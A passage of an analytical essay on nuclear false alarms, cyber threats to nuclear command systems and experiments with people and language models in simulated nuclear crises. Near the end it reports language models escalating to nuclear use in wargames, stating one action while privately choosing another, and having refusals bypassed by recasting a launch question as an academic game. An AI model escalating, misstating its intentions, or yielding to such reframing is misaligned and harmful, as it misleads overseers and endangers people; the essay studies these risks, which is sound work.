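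The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. It weighed each patch's effect on performance and service against the risk that a rival would exploit the flaw, and did not install every patch it could produce. Mayhem malfunctioned partway through the contest but still won, helped by its early lead. Its programs could keep earning points while the system that managed them was not working.

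Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, made the opposite choice in 2021. On 7 May an employee found a ransom note on a computer, and within about an hour staff had stopped the whole pipeline. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that they had done so to keep the attack from spreading to the pipeline's controls. Investigators later found no evidence that the intruders had reached those controls. The company began to restart the pipeline on 12 May, after fuel shortages and panic buying in several states.

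The shutdown was reasonable given what the staff knew. They could restart the pipeline later, but an intruder in its controls might have caused an irreversible accident. The shutdown also meant that the criminals, who wanted money, had stopped the fuel without touching the controls. Any system that shuts down on suspicion has this weakness, because an attacker can stop it just by raising suspicion.

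In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers it was meant to protect by sending them a faulty software update. The software, which watches for attacks from deep inside Windows, tried to read a twenty-first piece of data when it had received only twenty, and this crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals lost access to their systems.

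CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started and could not download the repair, so people had to fix them by hand. No attacker was involved. The customers had separate computers, but these suffered a common-cause failure because they all ran the same defensive software. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines before the rest received the update. Staging takes time, and an operator facing an urgent warning of attack would want to skip it.

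Newer systems use language models to find and repair flaws. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, and they also found 18 real flaws. A patch took about 45 minutes on average, which is fast for software repair but longer than the half-hour flight of an ICBM. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, checked and fixed them before sending the repairs to users. Such tools could make a launch system safer in peacetime, when engineers can examine every change, but these results give much less support for letting a machine rewrite its own software during an attack.

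### Frequent use and recoverable mistakes

The warnings from these cases apply to nuclear systems more directly than the successes do. If a small error rate, a badly designed standby switch or a shared update can defeat a system that people use often, it can also defeat one that they almost never use. Success against nine Iraqi missiles, or in a contest with fixed rules, is weaker evidence about nuclear systems. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants, but those settings are fairly predictable, whereas a nuclear attack would be new to every machine and crew that had to respond to it.

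Frequent use also lets engineers measure how often a defence fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes the wrong choice in fewer than one alarm in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 realistic alarms without an error. A busy network can produce that many quickly. A nuclear launch system is tested only by exercises and the occasional false warning, and people in an exercise usually know that their country is not under attack.

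Most of these defences could also recover from a mistake. A Patriot battery that misses may be able to fire again, and a pipeline can restart, although the deaths on the airliners were irreversible. A quick automatic response can therefore be acceptable in some defences when it would not be for launching ICBMs. The coalition could also accept restrictions on Patriot because it had other forces and its enemy was losing.

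People may fail to learn from a system's errors even when they use it often. Hawley warned the Army about over-reliance on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, and after the 2003 shootings an investigator told him he had predicted everything that went wrong. The Army had seen similar errors in tests between the two wars and left many uncorrected. An organisation that can ignore recurring errors in its own tests may even more easily dismiss a nuclear false alarm that happens once in a decade.

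Conventional defences could also start a crisis that a nuclear system then has to assess. Horowitz and colleagues warn that pressure to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. The aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 belonged to the United States and a close ally, and both governments investigated. If they had belonged to a nuclear-armed rival, its leaders would have had to decide whether the shooting was a mistake or the start of an attack.

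## False warnings and falsified readings on record

Warning systems have given false reports of nuclear attack since at least 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim that NORAD went to its highest level of alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says only that officers quickly realized the report was false.

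The best evidence on later American cases comes from a Senate inquiry, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which describes three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their readings. A threat assessment conference brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and begins to protect the forces, for example by preparing airborne command posts for take-off. A missile attack conference brings in the president, and nobody had convened one when the senators wrote.

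| Date | Reported attack | Actual cause | What exposed the error | Time taken | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass missile attack | Exercise data in the live system | Satellites and radars detected no missiles | About 6 minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | Anything from 2 to 2,020 missiles | A failed chip | Direct sensor data showed nothing, and the command posts' displays disagreed | 32 minutes | Threat assessment conference |
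| 26 September 1983 | Five American ICBMs | Probably sunlight on clouds | An officer's judgement, then ground radar | Under 5 minutes for the officer | Disputed, possibly the General Staff |
| 25 January 1995 | A possible submarine-launched missile | A Norwegian research rocket | Tracking showed it heading away from Russia | Within its 24-minute flight | President Yeltsin |
| 13 January 2018 | A missile heading for Hawaii | A drill that a worker took for real | A call to the US Pacific Command | 3 minutes to establish, 38 to correct | The governor and the public |

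### Exercise data on live screens

In November 1979 the false attack appeared simultaneously on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon's war room. Officials told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still attributes the error to a technician with a training tape. According to the National Security Archive, however, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

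Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Gulf News, citing The New York Times, says missile bases went on a low-level alert, but the Arms Control Association says bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

The test data looked convincing on the screens, but they had entered the system after the point where sensor readings come in, so officers could expose the error by asking the radar sites what they were seeing. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that people were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

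The best-known story about this alert may describe a different one. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979 in its 2012 collection, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the call matches the June alert, which ran from 2:25 to 2:57 a.m. in Washington. But Gates's explanation, that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer, matches the November alert, so he may have merged the two.

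Five days after the November alert, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Moscow had no access to the American sensor data that showed the warning was false, and aircraft taking off could have looked like preparation for an attack. When reporters later asked whether an American false alert could set off a Soviet one, a Pentagon official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

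### Zeros that became twos

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff could not see the error, because they had no display of what they were sending.

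The fault behind the June 1980 false alarms first appeared on 28 May, for six seconds, and nobody acted on it. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the next occurrence, on 3 June, from official documents that sometimes conflict. At 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 the duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, but at 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

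SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles, and those displays showed no attack. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. The airborne command post for the Pacific then took off. The senators say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, and asks why the officers could not have ended the incident much earlier.

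The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running its equipment as it had on 3 June to try to reproduce the error. Engineers had changed the program after the earlier alert to catch a repeat, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, says the change did not immediately detect the new error. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. Podvig thinks this is hard to justify, since people knew the system was producing false messages. But the duty officer seems to have been following his instructions, which were to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers to first compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

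NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was transmitting. Congress's General Accounting Office reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that a separate test centre, built for $16 million, should prevent a repeat of the 1979 accident.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alerts had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are defensible, because a faulty 46-cent chip led crews to start their bombers' engines, which was a real military response but far short of launching a missile.

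### Counting false indications

Hart and Goldwater also published counts of missile display conferences, which writers sometimes treat as counts of false alarms.

| Type of event | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

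Most of the routine conferences followed real events. Satellites had detected a heat source, such as a harmless missile test or natural infrared light, or operators had moved or adjusted a sensor. The yearly rate nearly tripled in 1980, and the senators do not explain why. The 147 possible threats better show how often officers had to consider whether an attack was under way, which was about once every four days.

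These counts leave out most of the errors relevant to a compromised machine. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of such events before June 1980.

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. One followed the exercise data and another the faulty chip. The October 1979 conference was called after a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he thought remained. The March 1980 conference followed a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands that included four real missile launches. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment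 Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

GAO is probably mistaken in listing a fifth conference, on 6 June. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says the alert stayed below the level of such a conference.

### What Petrov did

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite control centre south of Moscow received a warning that the United States had launched an ICBM. Four more warnings followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, judged that they were false.

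Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer the standard explanation in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch was about 32,000 km up, almost exactly in line with a Montana missile base and the sun. It viewed the base at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. High clouds, above most of the atmosphere, could have reflected sunlight into its sensors. They call this a guess, but the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the following year to watch the missile fields from a different angle.

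Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that Petrov checked other satellites and that their readings matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the warning, since the same clouds would probably not have reflected the sun towards another satellite. One of the accounts may be wrong, or the other satellites may have had a problem that nobody has described.

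Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and knew the system had been rushed into service. He was also suspicious because the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

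Accounts conflict about what Petrov did next. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to report the warning to his superiors. Chatham House says he told them it was a false alarm. Petrov told The Washington Post in 1999 that the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues consider this possible because officers there seem to have been calling him for information. If the alert had gone to them automatically, he could not have kept it from them, and his contribution was to tell them it was wrong.

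His advice still mattered, but it was probably not the only thing that prevented a nuclear war. Several command posts stood between him and the Soviet leadership. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure was normally to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. Bruce Blair disagreed, and thought leaders with only minutes to decide might have retaliated if their officers had reported an attack. Podvig has the stronger evidence on procedure, from Soviet documents, but no document can show what frightened leaders would have done.

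### A research rocket and a drill

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On a Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Outsiders can judge how seriously he took it only from Russian statements. The crews tracked the rocket heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes.

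The radar worked properly in this case, so a second sensor would not have exposed the mistake, but a telephone call to the right office could have prevented it.

The false public alert in Hawaii in 2018 came from the state's emergency agency, not from the military's sensors. The agency first said that a worker had chosen the wrong option on a computer during a drill, but the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, published that April, reported that he had believed the attack was real. A supervisor had played a recording that announced an exercise but also contained the words "this is not a drill". The worker could send the alert to every mobile phone in the state without a second person's approval.

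State officials confirmed within about three minutes that there was no missile, but people's phones did not receive a correction for 38 minutes. This was partly because the agency, which had made warnings quick to send, had not prepared a message for cancelling a false one.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

A fault can also cut off a system's readings. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, about a ninth of the American ICBM force, for up to an hour. A badly fitted circuit card had caused an underground computer to send messages at the wrong times, which interfered with messages from other control centres on the same network.

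The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles by radio from a command aircraft. Blair, writing in The New York Times in 2017, said the crews on the ground could not have fired them or told whether somebody else was trying to. Both statements can be true, since the aircraft used a separate link. When all 50 missiles disappeared from their screens, the crews could not tell at first whether the cause was a fault or an intruder.

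The United States treated the outage as a technical problem and sent security teams to inspect the silos. This was possible because it was peacetime and most of the force was still in contact. The loose card that caused the outage would have met one of the conditions of a fail-deadly system that counted lost contact as evidence of attack.

### Readings falsified on purpose

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the clearest documented case of malware showing operators normal readings while damaging their equipment. It attacked the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Ralph Langner, an engineer who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. A later version changed the motors' speed. The Institute for Science and International Security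 estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

The plant's automatic safety system received the same false readings, so it could not protect the machines either. Gauges whose readings did not pass through the infected controllers might have revealed the problem.

Stuxnet hid real damage, which is similar to hiding a missile launch. Normal readings are repetitive, so a short recording may be enough to hide either. Forging an attack would probably be harder, because false missiles have to follow believable paths and appear on each sensor at the right time. But the 1979 accident showed that a country may already have a convincing imitation attack on file for training its crews.

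No government has publicly confirmed a forged nuclear warning. A government that discovered one would have strong reasons to keep it secret, because announcing it would reveal a weakness and might create pressure to respond. Hart and Goldwater raised a related danger in 1980 when they asked whether officers who had dealt well with false data could also have recognised a real attack that followed stray data.

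The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one test, operators did not suspect an attack when their system crashed, because it often crashed anyway. Some programme officials thought their systems were secure and dismissed certain test results as unrealistic. GAO did not name the systems, so the findings cannot be applied directly to nuclear command.

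A 2022 GAO audit found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, and its contractors had not fully carried out six basic practices for managing cyber risk. This shows that even the people responsible for nuclear warheads may neglect routine security, though not that anyone could have broken into a weapon.

AI may make skilled attacks easier to carry out. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models had completed simulated attacks on computer networks.

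### How much the record can prove

Defence secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter in 1980 that another fault might cause a false alert, but said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these accidents, thought this too optimistic. He pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A Soviet exercise had triggered a separate conference only 11 weeks before the June alert.

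In the American cases, people identified the warnings as false mainly by checking independent information. They had to believe what the direct sensor feeds showed, but without those feeds they would have had little to go on except their sense of what was plausible. Petrov is the strongest case for human judgement, because he decided before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. People also caused or prolonged some of the incidents. Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little, since operators follow checklists and share the assumptions behind them.

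The record is also incomplete. The 1983 warning became public only in the 1990s, and the alert of 28 May 1980 only in 2012. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. Very little is known about false warnings in China, India or Pakistan. The known cases all ended without a launch, so they can show which checks have worked but not how often such checks fail.

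Statistics can say something about the missing failures, though not much. No country has launched nuclear weapons by mistake in about 65 years of missile warning. If the risk is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁶⁵. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 4.5 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of years and gives nearly the same answer:

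3/65 ≈ 4.6 per cent.

At 95 per cent confidence, the record is consistent with a yearly risk of mistaken launch anywhere from close to zero to about 4.6 per cent. The upper figure would mean roughly an 85 per cent chance of a mistaken launch over forty years.

The years were not alike, since a false warning during the Cuban Missile Crisis would have been far more dangerous than one in 1995. The limit is much weaker if only the most serious warnings are counted. If each of the four American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a 50 per cent chance of a launch, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four ended peacefully.

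## Experiments on people and language models in nuclear crises

Experimenters can put many groups through the same invented crisis and change one detail at a time. If the groups then behave differently, that detail is probably the reason. Nobody can rerun the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in this way to see what the same officers would have done in the middle of a war.

### Cabinets with hacked nuclear forces

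Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report a wargame in which players learn that an enemy may have broken into their country's NC3. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Thailand. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 18 per cent were students or beginners. About 16 per cent of the players had expertise in nuclear weapons or policy.

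Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country, Our State, whose forces matched those of its neighbour, Other State. Both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State and claims the territory. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. After discussing each scenario, the team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen kinds of action.

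The researchers varied only what the teams knew about hacking. Some teams were told that they had a cyber exploit, a way of breaking into Other State's NC3 that would probably stop it launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some were told that Other State had such an exploit against their own NC3, and that nobody was sure how to fix the vulnerability. Some were told both things, and some neither.

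| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | No exploit | No exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | No exploit | No exploit | 0% |

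No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit. The share of teams that went on nuclear alert rose from 33 per cent in the first scenario to 81 per cent in the second. Almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on alert in the second scenario, while teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

These percentages come from small numbers of teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, and only about nine or ten teams in the whole experiment used nuclear weapons. Half the teams held an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance that nine teams that used nuclear weapons would all hold one is about 1 in 500, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is probably real. Chance could easily explain the difference between 21 and 11 per cent, which is about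 six teams against three, and the gap in alerts in the first scenario, which is about twelve teams against eight.

The 9 per cent figure does not estimate how often real cabinets would use nuclear weapons, because the players knew that nobody would die. The differences between groups are more trustworthy, because the crisis was equally unreal for all of them.

### Fear of being hacked

Schneider and colleagues found almost no sign of the common worry that a government afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons will fire them while it still can. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so after the second. No team cited fear of the enemy's access in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

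Some of these players held back because they doubted their weapons would work. One explained, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". The players might have behaved differently if they had thought their weapons still worked but would stop working within the hour, which is closer to the pressure behind launch on warning.

Fear encouraged some teams to launch cyberattacks first. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability wrote that it had to assume its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system was compromised, so it would attack Other State's to buy time. In the first scenario, however, having a vulnerability seems to have discouraged attacks, since teams with one used their exploit about half as often as teams without. The prospect of being hacked in return deterred some teams in a mild crisis, but hardly any once Other State had invaded.

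### Why players used the exploit

Players said they used the exploit mainly to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it was less likely to escalate the crisis than bombing, because Other State might not find out who was responsible. In the second scenario, 43 plans described an effort to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack, though 19 of the 39 also included other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. The frequent use of cyberattacks fits the cyber commitment problem, in which a state has a reason to use a secret intrusion before it stops working.

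Schneider and colleagues attribute the players' behaviour to overconfidence. They described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. But the briefing said the exploit had a "high probability of success", so relying on it was not foolish. Players who simply believed the briefing would attack when they held an exploit and hold back when their own weapons might not work, which is roughly what happened.

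The teams without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. The researchers had told them they had no access to Other State's NC3, but just over 30 per cent still included a cyberattack on it in their second plan.

Some teams responded to a vulnerability by giving up control of their own weapons. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and to tell Other State about the plan. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues say that many teams turned to delegation or automation, but give no number.

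The players faced no consequences for these plans, because the game had no opposing team to respond to them. They also decided in teams, which restrained some of them. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement and would have only minutes to decide, whereas the teams had about three hours for two scenarios.

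### Which networks invite an attack

The exploit in the wargame was deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a single intrusion is unlikely to disable a country's whole nuclear force unless its NC3 is highly centralised and has very few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) draws on the wargame to make a theoretical argument about how a network's layout affects this danger, but reports no new experiment.

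She expects a network with a few large hubs and few routes between them to encourage a deliberate first strike, because an attacker can be fairly sure of crippling it. Entanglement with conventional forces is also most dangerous in such a network, because the shared hubs are tempting targets in a conventional war. A network of many small centres with many links is much harder to disable, but it is expensive and less efficient. If conventional forces share it, its complexity also makes accidental nuclear use more likely.

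Modern warning networks combine the two layouts. They have many sensors, so corrupting one has little effect, but they send their data to a few large processing centres. Schneider thinks an intruder would struggle to shut such a centre down for long. She worries more about one inserting false data there, because even small changes could lead operators to distrust everything the system reports. Forces already on high alert might then use a weapon by accident.

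The wargame's teams knew that they might be unable to launch, but they saw no forged attack and received no altered information, so the wargame did not test this danger. Schneider cites the wargame and historical cases as evidence that people are cautious about nuclear false alarms. Only the historical cases support that claim, because the wargame's scenarios contained no false alarm.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

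A more direct way to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more frightening is to describe the threat to people and ask how they would respond. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) did this in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

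Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, while others read that a computer would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second public sample and with members of parliament. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives fuller results for the later studies.

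| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defied it | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not a significant difference |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not a significant difference |

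In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat that Putin controlled. Even so, overall support for defying Putin remained between 42 and 47 per cent.

In the second study, the researchers removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. That effect may depend on how strongly the text emphasises the loss of human control.

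The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they thought it hardly more likely to lead to nuclear war. Only the public's answers therefore support the claim that automation makes a threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

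Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that political elites and the public usually respond to such changes in the same direction. The MPs' answers suggest that this may not hold for nuclear weapons. MPs may know more about deterrence than the public, but only 117 took part, and each read both versions of the threat, which could have encouraged consistent answers.

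Participants in all three studies were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, which removed the doubts an enemy would normally have about a secret launch computer. The threat was meant to protect an invasion, so the results provide little evidence about whether an automatic system would deter a nuclear attack on its owner.

### People who trust the machine too much

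The British public expected an automatic launcher to cause more accidents. But people who distrust machines in general may still accept a particular machine's advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a future officer in Petrov's position might believe a computer's false alarm.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, an effect that levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also affected how much participants relied on advice, as did whether the researchers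 described the adviser as highly competent.

If warning crews behave the same way, a short introduction to a new AI system could make them more likely to accept a false report than if they had learned nothing about it. But members of the public answering a survey are a poor substitute for a trained crew, and someone identifying aircraft at home has no reason to fear that hesitating will kill millions of people.

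### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can simulate a crisis far more often with language models than with busy professionals, and defence ministries are already exploring the models' use as advisers. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries, and all five tended to escalate. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

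Much of this early work used single decisions or very simple games, as Kenneth Payne of King's College London points out in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through crises lasting many turns. He ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

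On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

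New Scientist reported that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Large strategic attacks were rare. Payne found that no model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and the conflict escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. This suggests that automating a threat may not make an opponent back down.

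That 95 per cent is not directly comparable with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the wargame, because the models had more chances to use them. Each human team made one plan for that scenario, while an average game between models lasted about 16 turns and gave the two sides about 32 chances in total. If each chance carried an independent 9 per cent probability of nuclear use, about 95 per cent of games with 32 chances would include at least one use. The models may still be more aggressive than people, but these two figures do not establish that.

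The models also behaved differently when a scenario had a deadline.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

These figures are calculated from Payne's win rates and leave out the games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive without a deadline but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at the deadline. If the deadline made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of all six of its wins falling in the eight deadline games. Payne calls this a natural experiment, but the deadline games also had different scenarios, which might explain the change. A nuclear warning system always works to a deadline, so a test without one could miss the behaviour that matters most.

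Payne's design may have encouraged aggression in other ways. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which gave the models less reason to compromise. The instructions also described one of the two countries' leaders as willing to take risks. No group of people played the same games for comparison. Payne also reports that the models' behaviour supports some of Schelling's and Kahn's ideas, but this is weak evidence that the theories are right, because the models' training data probably included a great deal about both men.

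The models' written reasons need similar caution, because a model may write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it made its choice. Payne built the experiment partly to investigate this possibility.

### How the wording changes the answer

Small changes in presentation can affect whether a model will discuss a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models. Several, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

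In that game, two invented countries compete for a resource called oranium, and each chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10 in every round. Level 9 arms nuclear weapons and level 10 launches them. Every model gets the same history of nine rounds and chooses the next move. Only the language of the prompt changes, which isolates its effect. But only one country has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates its opponent and ends the game. A model that launches them may simply be playing well, because the strike wins the game without retaliation.

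*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. It cites earlier research showing that the format of a question and the order of the options can change a model's answer. This is a security problem for a launch system. If harmless changes in wording can alter a model's advice, an intruder may be able to change it by editing a few words of the input, without touching the model.

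### Whether people would switch the machine off

None of these experiments was designed to test whether people would disable a launch or warning system that an enemy might control. One team in the wargame suggested something close to this when it proposed to "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level", which apparently meant disconnecting the network and letting the nuclear forces operate independently. That might shut out the intruder, but it would also make it harder for the country's leaders to stop a launch.

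A wargame could test whether people switch off a launch computer that may be compromised when they have another way to retaliate. Every team's computer would have a 15 per cent chance of being compromised, but only half the teams would have secure submarines that could retaliate without it. Under the earlier illustrative thresholds, a team should switch the computer off if the risk is above about 4 per cent with secure submarines, or 29 per cent without other forces. The teams with submarines should therefore switch it off, and the others should leave it on.

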